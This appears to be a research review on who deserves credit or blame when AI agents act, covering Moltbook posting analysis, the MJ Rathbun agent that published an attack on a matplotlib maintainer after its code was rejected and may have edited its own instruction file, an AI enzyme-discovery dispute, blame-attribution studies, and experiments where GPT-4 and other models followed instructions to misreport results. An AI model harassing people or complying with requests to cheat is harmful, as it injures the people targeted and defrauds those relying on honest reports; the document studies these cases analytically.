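The method can easily misclassify an autonomous agent as a prompted one. The heartbeat sets when an agent checks the forum, but the agent may choose not to post. If it posts at each check with probability *p*, independently of the other checks, its long-run CoV is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half of its checks would have a CoV of 0.71 and count as unclear, even though nobody had prompted it. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to count as autonomous.

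A more serious problem is that Moltbook went offline during the study. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. If an agent posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it, with a 72-hour gap between, its CoV would be about 2.0 and it would count as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing this one. The problem affects only agents that posted both before and after the shutdown, and about two-thirds of agents first posted after it. Still, the share of regular agents was much higher in short periods that didn't include the shutdown (47.9% on 3–6 February and 39.3% on 7–10 February).

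Li's main check on the method also relies on the shutdown. Moltbook reset every agent's login, so a person had to reconnect each one. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, and takes this as confirmation that people were prompting them. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Li says the scheduled agents came back first because they didn't need to be reconnected. The order of return is poor evidence if every agent needed a person's help. Testing the method on agents whose prompting was known would have been much better, but Li had none. Neither the content of the posts nor the owners' profiles were related to the timing.

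The paper's best-known claim is that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li found the first post on each theme and checked how regularly its author posted. Three posted irregularly, one was in the unclear group, and two could not be classified. Since only 15.3% of agents count as autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51). The first post to contain a keyword such as "existence" may also have been unrelated to the posts that later went viral.

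Li adds that most of the themes became much rarer after the shutdown, when people had to reconnect their agents. But posts that used the phrase "my human" were among those that declined most, and Li traces that phrase to suggestions in Moltbook's own instructions to agents. A decline after the shutdown is therefore not enough to show that people had started a theme. The phrase also shows that the content of a post can come from the platform, as well as from the agent's owner or the model.

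### What a regular schedule leaves open

Even a perfect measure of timing would identify only who triggered a post, not who chose its subject. Each time a scheduled agent runs, it reads files that somebody has written for it. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that a file named SOUL.md describes the agent's beliefs and personality, and that other files contain its posting rules and what it should remember between sessions. If the owner writes that the agent worships crustaceans, and the agent posts about the Church of Molt on schedule a month later, the owner still chose the subject. Conversely, a person can type "post something" at an odd hour and let the model pick the topic.

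Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, provide direct evidence that regular agents have active owners. They interviewed the owners of 11 agents selected for running on a regular schedule, by a looser definition than Li's. All 11 owners had configured their agents themselves and supplied guidance or source material. Those whose agents had the most varied output tended to revise that material when the agent began to repeat itself. The interviews can't show how much the typical owner does, because the owners volunteered and described their own habits, and the researchers chose half of the people they approached for their unusually original agents.

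Very regular timing can even be a sign of human control. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in the early part of Li's data, almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four with a script. However, their comments were more varied than other agents', which counts somewhat against a single operator.

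To find out how much of Moltbook's content comes from the agents' personality files and how much from their models, someone would need to run several files on each of several models and compare what the agents write about. Timing can't replace this crossed design because it contains no information about either contribution.

### The MJ Rathbun attack

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps to maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) describes how it began, and later reports supply the rest:

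1. The agent's account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib. The task had the label "Good first issue".
2. Shambaugh closed the proposal.
3. The agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog that accused him of prejudice.
4. It later published an apology, in which it promised to read projects' policies and to focus on "the work, not the people", as Gizmodo reports.
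5. Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously.
6. The operator then deleted the machine on which the agent had run, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

Shambaugh published the operator's statement and the agent's SOUL.md file in a post also available as AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The file begins by describing the agent as important and "a scientific programming God!" Its instructions are to have strong opinions, "call things out", support free speech, and not back down if it is right, but also "Don't be an asshole". The file does not mention Shambaugh or suggest attacking people who reject the agent's code, and it contains none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

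The file may combine text from OpenClaw, the operator and the agent. OpenClaw supplies a default version that permits agents to edit it. The operator could also change it, and spelling mistakes such as "Your a" and "1st ammendment" suggest that a person wrote at least those lines. Other lines read like a model's writing. The operator claims not to know when the lines about standing firm and free speech appeared or changed. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, so any edits it made may have drawn on what it read there.

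If the agent did write the combative lines, it was partly its own delegator, because later runs followed instructions that an earlier run had left. Counting everything in the file as the operator's contribution would then be misleading. But the operator chose to run an agent that could rewrite its own instructions and, by the operator's own account, gave it little attention.

The operator admits giving the agent the general job of finding and fixing bugs in scientific software, and telling it to blog often about its work. The operator's messages were mostly short, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up, and reports telling the agent afterwards only to "act more professional". The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, as The Decoder's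 *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The account proposed the change and replied to the rejection with the attack | Public record on GitHub |
| Proposal, attack and apology came within 59 hours of continuous activity | Public timestamps |
| The SOUL.md file is genuine | Operator's and agent's published copies match, except for some missing lines at the end of the agent's copy |
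| Who wrote each line of the file | Style and spelling; an edit history would settle it |
| The operator did not order the attack | Operator's word |
| The operator did not read it first | Operator's word |
| The operator sent only short messages | Operator's word; the chat log would settle it |
| Several companies' models ran the agent | Operator's word; the companies' records could confirm it |

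The two copies of the file match, but the operator controlled the agent and could have supplied both, so they do not prove what the file contained on the day of the attack.

Shambaugh gives a 75% probability that the agent acted without the operator's direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that there was no agent and a person wrote the post or had a chatbot write it. His evidence against the last possibility is strong. The agent researched and published long posts faster than a person could by hand, and the posts have many habits of AI writing, while the operator's own statement has spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. The 5% may still be slightly too high, because he bases it partly on Li's study, which he takes to show that people pretending to be bots produced about 54% of Moltbook's activity. Li's figure is actually the share of classifiable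 agents with irregular timing, and most of those may well have been real agents that sometimes received prompts.

Speed and style are much less useful for telling the first two possibilities apart. They are evidence that a model wrote the words, but it would have written them just as quickly if the operator had sent a one-line message asking for revenge. The 59 hours of activity don't rule out such a message either. Shambaugh finds a deliberate attack less likely because the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, and because there was little reason to expect the post to spread. However, the operator let the agent run for another six days and remained anonymous. Shambaugh's odds seem reasonable, but they depend on guesses about the operator's motives.

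Researchers could still test part of the explanation by running several models with the published file and with OpenClaw's default file, rejecting each agent's code many times in the same words, and counting the attacks. If attacks were common with the published file and almost absent with the default, the file would be a plausible cause. Differences between the models would show how much the choice of model matters. The researchers would have to guess which models to use, because nobody has said publicly which one wrote the post. The experiment would also measure only how likely such a post is under these instructions. Finding out whether the operator asked for this one would require the chat log, which may have disappeared with the machine.

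Shambaugh thinks the exact answer matters little for people in his position, because easy, untraceable harassment is now possible either way. It matters more for anyone who must decide whether the operator is legally liable, or whether a developer should change the model or the file.

### The enzyme discovery

In the Rathbun case, the person behind the agent claimed to have done very little, which reduced the operator's share of the blame. Companies that report successes have the opposite reason to play down the human part, since it makes their product look more capable. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". (CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes.)

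Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* gives the company's description of the search for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The scientists asked for "interesting new examples" in a huge database of genetic sequences, and 950 agents searched for 21 hours. They picked out 3,500 of the enzymes, which were then narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme and filed a report, and people then analysed and tested the finding. The enzymes belong to jumbo phages, large viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs.

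A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had used Claude for much of that time. He had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. The New York Times reviewed messages and other records, which seem to confirm that Claude was extensively involved in his research.

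| | Anthropic | Mestre |
|---|---|---|
| Had anyone found the system before? | Knows of no earlier publication | Found the enzymes in 2022 and the RNA arrays more than a year ago, but had not published them |
| Did his work reach the model? | Did not train Claude on users' conversations, and its biologists cannot read them | Possible, but he has no proof |
| How much did people guide the search? | High-level direction only | Probably more than "autonomous discovery" suggests |

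The two accounts are compatible on the first question because Anthropic refers to published work and Mestre's was unpublished. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in California, confirms that researchers in the field had known about the enzymes for years. This makes the discovery less new, but Claude could still have found the enzymes independently.

On the second question, Mestre notes that Claude used data from the same 2022 experiment that his group had analysed to identify the RNA arrays. He calls the resemblance striking but accepts that coincidences happen and that people in the field do similar things. The experiment recorded the RNA made by a microbe infected with jumbo phages, so anyone who suspected that these phages made unusual RNA would have had good reason to look at it. Information about the enzymes may also have reached Claude through a public source, because a company Mestre had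 worked for filed a patent covering them in 2023, and patent applications normally become public after about 18 months. However, the filing predates his work on the arrays, and Anthropic regards noticing the arrays as Claude's main contribution.

Mestre considers the third question the more promising one. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he suggests that Anthropic's scientists already knew of the sequences and steered Claude towards them with prepared data. Nobody has published evidence of that, but people clearly contributed more than one sentence in a prompt. They chose the enzyme family and the database and gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, counts four of the technical report's six authors as senior molecular biologists.

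*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) cites session transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the unusual repeats. It also links this behaviour to signals inside the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the model can notice such a pattern by reading the sequence, but something in the prompt, or in what the model had learned, may have made it look more closely at jumbo phages.

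Three sets of records would settle most of the dispute:

- Everything the agents could read: the exact prompts, the five examples, any instructions on how to rank candidates, any files prepared in advance, and the documents that the agents retrieved. The New York Times reports that Anthropic's scientists did not describe their precise prompts.
- The history of the project, including earlier searches and the prompts for them. If the scientists ran ten searches and revised the instructions each time, the record of the successful one alone would understate what they contributed.
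- A search of the training data for Mestre's drafts, preferably by an outsider. His group's nickname for the enzymes, "jumbotrons", would be a useful term to look for, along with sequences and phrases that appear only in his files.

The first two would show how much people directed the search, but not whether the model had learned of the enzymes in training, because the transcript could look the same whether the model partly remembered a pattern or found it for the first time. The third could answer that question but would provide no information about the prompts.

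Anthropic could repeat the search with other examples, or with none, to see whether the agents still report the arrays, which records can't show. It could also run the original prompts on a model trained before Mestre shared his findings. Success would show that the model didn't need his data, but failure would be hard to interpret because the older model would also be less capable.

### Measuring how much research AI leads

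Companies also publish figures for AI's share of their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. That figure is for August, up from less than 1% in February, and covers work rated at a level called AL4, which people still supervise.

Anthropic had its own models rate the work. Models that rate work from its records may miss contributions the records don't show, such as an idea a researcher suggested in conversation. They may also be poor at imagining how the work would have gone without either party, as the judges were in Lu and colleagues' experiment on missing agents. A constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than the trend, if the same model rated both months with the same instructions. Researchers could measure the bias by rating a random sample of the work themselves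 without seeing the models' ratings.

This kind of share can also rise without AI taking over any work that people used to do. Suppose people lead 99 projects and Claude leads one. If Claude then also does 34 small analyses that nobody would otherwise have done, it leads 35 of 134 projects, or 26%, while people still lead the same 99. Whether this has happened at Anthropic depends on how its index weighs large and small pieces of work.

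In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI counted human interventions, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one.

Interventions are easier to verify than leadership because each one leaves a message or an action in the log. But counting them gives approving a download the same weight as supplying the idea that solved the problem. It also misses help given at the start. A researcher may intervene less after writing a three-page plan than after writing a single sentence. Counting interventions only in successful tasks leaves out the tasks that failed despite help.

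The two companies' figures can't show which system is more independent, because Anthropic's is a share of all its AI research and OpenAI's is a share of the successful tasks of one length. A system could lead a quarter of a company's research and still need help with most of its long tasks.

To find out how many of the interventions were necessary, OpenAI could save the state of each task just before a person steps in, let the agent continue several times without help, and compare its success rate with that of runs that received help. The same test on a sample of Anthropic's AL4 work would measure how much the supervision contributes.

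## Studies of whom people credit and blame

People often decide who is to blame for something an AI did before anyone has measured what the delegator and the worker each contributed. Psychologists study these judgments by inventing a case, changing details for some participants and comparing the answers. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, invented a user named Henry Brown and a general-purpose AI that hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, causing losses in the millions. They varied how much the AI decided for itself:

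- Low agency: Brown tells the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank.
- Medium agency: Brown asks only for it to "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses to hack the bank.
- High agency: Brown asks for nothing. He mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign, and the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence and decides to hack the bank.

Each participant read one version, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen what happened.

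### Swapping the human and the AI

In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles in the low- and medium-agency versions, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. About 160 people from the UK and the US took part in each of the two experiments. These are the average ratings, with the delegator's first and the worker's second:

| | Instruction | Cause | Blame | Foreseeability |
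|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructs AI | Hack the bank | 82 and 62 | 87 and 47 | 81 and 52 |
| Human instructs AI | Make money | 51 and 80 | 50 and 74 | 42 and 69 |
| AI instructs human | Hack the bank | 56 and 84 | 57 and 87 | 65 and 76 |
| AI instructs human | Make money | 27 and 93 | 26 and 94 | 32 and 81 |

When the instruction was only to make money, participants put more blame on the hacker, whether human or AI. When the instruction was to hack the bank, they put more blame on the human, whether the human gave the instruction or carried it out.

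Each kind of agent appears in each role, so the table works like a crossed design. With the vague instruction, workers received on average 46 more points of blame than delegators, and humans received 22 more than AIs. With the explicit instruction, humans received 35 more points than AIs, and delegators received 5 more than workers.

Carro and Lagnado think that people see a human worker as free to refuse an order and an AI worker as a tool under someone's control. This would explain why participants gave 47 points of blame to an AI that followed a criminal order and 87 to a human who did the same, but the study did not measure how much control participants thought each party had. Carro and Lagnado also recruited separate samples for the original and reversed versions, and they called Brown "a malicious user" when he ordered the hacking but just "a user" when he asked for money. The word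 "malicious" may account for some of the difference between Brown's scores of 87 and 50.

In the high-agency version, the AI received 73 points of blame and Brown 49, almost the same as in the medium-agency version. Having the AI choose the goal as well as the crime, rather than only the crime, made no detectable difference.

### Why blame is a poor measure of contribution

Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party. When Brown ordered the hacking, they put the likelihood at 24 out of 100 without him and 22 without the AI. A leave-one-out calculation based on these estimates would give the two nearly equal scores, but participants gave Brown almost twice as much blame. When the AI gave the order and Brown carried it out, the estimates were 31 without the AI and 29 without Brown, and he again received far more blame.

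The ratings also depended on how Carro and Lagnado described the AI. In one experiment they split it into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried out the plan. Brown made the same vague request as before, but his blame rating fell from 50 to 28. Participants blamed the tool, which acted last, slightly more than the planning model (79 versus 70). Under the rule in the Who&When dataset, the planning model would be at fault instead, because it went wrong first.

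Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests had a similar effect. Brown's blame for the vague request fell to 36, although in this version he had also gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The developer received about 82 and the AI 68, slightly below its original 74. Participants did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame, so Brown's rating could have stayed the same when the developer was added.

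An invented case can show which facts people consider relevant to fairness. In this one, they cared about who chose the crime and, probably, whether that party could have refused. People might well think a company or court unfair if it ignored those facts. But widespread agreement doesn't make a judgment fair. For example, it is hard to see why Brown should deserve less blame because somebody describes the AI as two programs instead of one.

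These experiments can't show who contributed what, because the researchers decide that when they write the story. Participants know that the AI chose to hack the bank only because they read it in the story. In the case of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer, who contributed what is in dispute. The chat log is missing, and people's reactions to a summary of the case can't replace it as evidence.

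Niszczota and Gruetzner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, let 491 people spend some of their own money to reduce the earnings of others who had completed a task with a language model. Paying to punish someone is stronger evidence of disapproval than giving a rating, which costs nothing, but it is no better as evidence of how much of the work the model did.

### Where the AI's share of the fault goes

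Carro and Lagnado's participants could blame the AI as much as they liked, but an American jury cannot assign fault to an AI system because it is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to the blame people would otherwise give the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases of accidental harm: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed someone with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript, and the deletion of business data.

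Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that the AI could not be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. They did so in roughly 40% of answers about the manuscript and 37% about the deleted data, but in 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the weight-loss plan. Participants who thought everyday AI systems have feelings or can plan were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI.

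Three participants gave the same first answer about the manuscript and then redistributed the AI's 15% in different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Deployer takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| All three shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Victim and user gain, deployer loses | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

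Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where some of the AI's share of the blame shifts to the victim or the user. With the second row of the table as the baseline, this happened in 71 of 97 answers (73%). The user alone gained blame in 31 of them, the victim alone in 23, and both in 17. With the third row as the baseline, it happened in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

The 73% figure is the relevant one for someone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee. The 27% figure is better evidence that removing the AI changed how people saw the other parties, because removing any party raises the remaining shares even if nobody's opinion changes. Even the 27% probably includes people who just reconsidered their first answer. The researchers had no group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still listed, but they could check how much people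 revised the 292 answers that had assigned the AI no fault.

Blame that shifts to the victim can reduce their compensation, because the usual American rules award victims less when their share of fault is larger. If the blame shifts to the user instead, the victim may have trouble collecting, since users generally have less money than companies.

The exact percentages deserve some caution, because people were fairly consistent about who was more at fault but much less consistent about how much more. Nguyen and colleagues also asked whether each party had helped to cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When they compared pairs of parties that had caused harm unintentionally, the party that met more of these conditions received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the shares of fault had been shuffled at random. When both parties met exactly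 the same conditions, their shares were within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% at random.

In the last round, some participants learned of a legal rule with a threshold at which a small change in the percentages of fault could greatly change what the victim received, and an on-screen calculator showed the effect. They crossed the threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only of rules without one. One participant reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to allow compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Such cases were rare, but they suggest that a percentage of fault sometimes reflects the result a juror wants.

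### Less credit and the same blame

In 2023, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that a person can deserve blame for harm through carelessness alone, however little work they did, but deserves credit only if they put in effort, showed talent or made a sacrifice. Someone who publishes a chatbot's text without checking it can therefore be fully to blame if it is false but earn little credit if it is excellent. Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that people who supervise AI at work will remain responsible for its mistakes while losing the chance to achieve anything of their own.

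For *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues ran an experiment in 2023 with 1,802 people in the UK, the US, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who wrote a blog post by hand, with a standard language model, or with a personalised one trained on Robin's earlier writing, and published it after only skimming it. The post was either very useful or full of harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

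The table gives the change in the average rating compared with writing by hand:

| | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, standard model | −18.5 | −24.7 | −11.8 |
| Credit, personalised model | −4.2 | −7.2 | −6.7 |
| Blame, standard model | +11.4 | +5.5 | −3.1 |
| Blame, personalised model | +13.2 | +2.7 | +2.2 |

In Singapore, a programming error spoiled the comparison with writing by hand. The drop in credit for the standard model is statistically reliable in all three countries. The only reliable changes in blame are the two increases in the UK, where the AI added to Robin's blame.

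Robin received 14 to 18 more points of credit with the personalised model than with the standard one in the UK, the US and Singapore. The 5-point difference in China could be due to chance. Earp and colleagues report that Robin did not get significantly less credit with the personalised model than for writing by hand, but the credit was lower in every country where the two were compared, so a small loss is still likely. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* extends the finding to pictures. In two studies with 774 people in the UK, artists got more credit for a painting if the AI had learned from their own work, although people didn't find the painting more beautiful.

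Earp and colleagues also found that in every version, Robin got more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one. This is weak support for the theory because the two ratings used different scales and the gap was there even when Robin used no AI. The changes in the table are better evidence because each compares credit with credit or blame with blame.

A more serious objection is that the experiment doesn't separate using AI from making little effort. In the standard version, Robin types a few short prompts, which is clearly less work than writing a post. Participants might have given much more credit to someone who spent a day on the instructions and corrected three drafts, but the experiment didn't test this. It also didn't include someone who paid a human ghostwriter. If participants had given that person just as little credit, the loss of credit would have more to do with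 delegation than with AI.

This objection limits the theory but doesn't refute it, because Porsdam Mann and colleagues already base credit on effort and skill. It does mean that having used AI is a poor reason to deny someone credit. For example, the good leaders of AI teams in the experiment by Weidmann and colleagues deserved credit for what they did.

### Forgetting which work involved AI

Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend that authors disclose how they used a language model and submit their prompts with the finished text. Even honest authors can make mistakes when they disclose from memory. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with ideas and then develop them in writing, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, participants were asked which ideas and texts had involved AI. They were less accurate about work done with AI,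 and least accurate when the chatbot had helped with only the idea or only the writing.

That mixed case is probably the most common in ordinary work, and it is also where a fair division of credit depends most on who did which part. Saved prompts and drafts should carry more weight than people's later accounts of how much they did, even when those people have no reason to lie.

### Asking for a result without asking for the cheating

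In the experiments so far, people judge a delegator. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what delegators do when cheating pays. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting would earn 35 cents, while reporting a six every time would earn 60.

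Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, in one of three ways:

| How the participant reported | What the participant chose | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | The number to report after each roll | about 95% |
| Through rules | The number the program should report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Through examples | One of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | about 50% |
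| Through a goal | A setting on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were almost the same in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

The 15% figure exaggerates the effect of the dial, though people evidently did cheat more when they could do so without spelling it out. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who picked a setting at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time. But random choices would also have put only 14% at full profit, and far more people chose it. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the total each participant asked for, instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

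Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human worker and for an AI worker. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for significantly more of it from the AI. The workers, however, behaved very differently. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives the shares that obeyed when told to cheat as much as possible:

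| | Human workers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Reporting income for tax | 26% | 61% |

In the tax task, people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. The human workers could earn a bonus for following instructions, so those who refused gave up that bonus.

To check whether people had phrased their requests differently for the two kinds of worker, the researchers gave the human workers the instructions written for the AI and gave the AI those written for humans. This replay produced the same pattern, so the difference in obedience came mostly from the workers and not from the prompts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 obeyed between 79% and 98% of such requests in the die-roll task. These models and GPT-4 are old, so newer models may refuse more often.

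The context could also change the workers' behaviour. General reminders about fairness had little effect on most of the models. The most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the delegator's prompt forbidding the worker to misreport die rolls under any circumstances.

### When a vague instruction deserves blame

Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed Brown much less when he asked only for money than when he ordered the hacking. A delegator who wants a forbidden result therefore has a reason to stay vague, and Köbis and colleagues found that many people choose a vague option when they have one. Nobody has yet combined the two experiments by asking observers how much blame people deserve for setting the dial to maximum profit. If observers were more lenient towards them than towards those who wrote "always report six", they would be rewarding vaguer wording from people who wanted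 the same thing.

How much a delegator is to blame for a vague instruction depends largely on whether the worker had an honest way to follow it. In the die-roll task, the only way to earn more than 35 cents was to misreport, so anyone who understood the task and chose maximum profit was asking for dishonesty. "Generate money quickly" can be an innocent request because there are many legal ways to make money. It becomes harder to excuse if the delegator has seen the AI break into accounts before, or sets a target that no legal method could reach in the time allowed. This is close to Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame, which depends on what an agent should have expected before it acted.

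A careless instruction is also riskier when the worker is less likely to object. More than half of the human workers didn't carry out an openly dishonest request, which gave some protection, while GPT-4 gave very little. A person delegating to such a model can often reduce the risk by adding one sentence that forbids the obvious way to cheat.

Choosing a dishonest worker can serve the same purpose as giving a vague instruction. In another of their studies, Köbis and colleagues let people choose a human or machine worker after seeing its earlier die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest workers of both kinds, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest one if it was a machine. Those delegators never had to write a dishonest prompt, so a record of their instructions alone would make the cheating look like the worker's idea.

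## Legal rules and proposals for assigning responsibility

Courts and regulators have to decide questions such as who owns a picture, who infringed a copyright or who must pay for damage. They rarely have to work out everyone's share of a result. The same kind of prompt can matter a lot in one of these decisions and little in another. In the United States, someone who only types prompts doesn't own the resulting picture. A German court held OpenAI, not the users, responsible when simple prompts made ChatGPT print song lyrics. But under EU law, a company that prompts a chatbot to rank job applicants may take on the legal duties of the chatbot's maker.

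### Who is the author of prompted work

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give people enough control over the output to make them its authors. American copyright protects how a person expresses an idea but not the idea itself. In the Office's view, a prompt conveys ideas, and the AI system determines most of the expression.

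The Office tested this by asking Google's Gemini for an image of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, colouring or pose, so Gemini supplied them. It also left out the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office entered the same prompt again, it got a very different cat, so the prompt could not have determined the image's creative expression.

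The legal argument comes from cases about people who hire someone to carry out their idea. Detailed directions don't make the hiring party an author unless the other person's work is "rote or mechanical transcription". The Copyright Office adds that a person has even less control when software rewrites the prompt. GPT-4 rewrote prompts in the image experiment by Jahani and colleagues.

Some commenters objected that a user may revise a prompt hundreds of times, like a painter who keeps adding paint until the canvas looks right. The Office replied that copyright doesn't reward effort, and that each revision only rolls the dice again. The second claim is too strong, because in the image experiment people's later prompts produced images closer to the target picture than their earlier ones did, even after the researchers averaged over ten images per prompt. Chance alone would not explain that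 improvement. But a closer match doesn't prove that people controlled enough of the details to be authors.

Material a person adds to the context can support a copyright claim even when their instructions don't. One artist gave an AI system her own drawing of a masked face with roses and asked for a realistic version. Her outline, the leaves and the position of the features were still visible in the result, so the U.S. Copyright Office registered the parts she had drawn. It refused to register another picture, made by applying the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's photograph, because the photograph was not clearly visible in the output. People can also hold copyright in their creative arrangement of AI images in a comic book, or in their own changes to an image.

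If a user authored only part of an AI-generated picture, the rest has no author under copyright law, and credit for it does not pass to the AI or its developer. Unlike a Shapley calculation, copyright law doesn't have to divide credit for the whole result.

### Other countries and later cases

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court reached a different result in *Li v. Liu*, which the U.S. Copyright Office also describes. Li had made a picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court agreed that only a human can be an author, but decided that Li was one for selecting more than 150 prompts and then making further adjustments.

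The Beijing court and the American Office interpret repeated prompting differently. The court saw the adjustments as Li's own choices, while the Office treats a user who keeps revising as someone who ends up accepting what the system offers. The number of prompts can't explain the disagreement, because in the same year as the Beijing decision the Office refused to register the AI-generated part of a picture whose maker, Jason Allen, reported using at least 624 prompts. Japan's guidelines are closer to the Chinese view, since they consider the amount and content of the instructions, the number of attempts and the user's selection among the results.

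The Beijing court has since required better proof. In a case it publicised in 2025, a person claiming rights to a picture lost after providing only a later reconstruction of how it was made and no original records.

A US appeals court confirmed in March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that copyright law requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the only author, so the court didn't have to decide how much prompting would make a person the author of a machine's output.

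A German case, AG München (2026), concerned three logos that the claimant had made with partly detailed and partly repeated prompts, according to the Bavarian state's legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2026). The argument against copyright protection was that users can't foresee the result and only commission it, as they might commission another person. By this comparison, no one would own the logos, because an AI system can't hold copyright as a human designer could.

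### Who infringes when a chatbot prints a song

GEMA, a German music rights organisation, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI argued that the users were responsible because the lyrics would not have appeared without their prompts (Euronews, 2025). The Regional Court Munich I rejected this argument on 11 November 2025.

OpenAI was in effect doing a leave-one-out calculation with no prompt as the reference state. It was right that the lyrics would not have appeared without the prompt, but they would not have appeared without the model either. The court looked at where the words came from. It found that OpenAI had used the lyrics as training data, prepared that data, trained the models and designed their architecture (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). The prompts were simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and supplied none of the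 content.

GEMA also submitted other outputs for all nine songs, produced by asking for the lyrics, the guitar chords or the chorus. The court mentioned them to show that the models could reproduce the songs repeatedly, but they are also good evidence about the users' role, because the songs appeared even though the questions varied.

OpenAI objected that chance affects what its models write. The court answered that giving the public access to the lyrics was enough, and that mistakes in an answer did not matter if the song was still recognisable. For the song "36 Grad", ChatGPT had given the chorus word for word and then invented a verse. The court also found that the models themselves contained unlawful copies of the lyrics, an infringement that doesn't depend on anyone writing a prompt.

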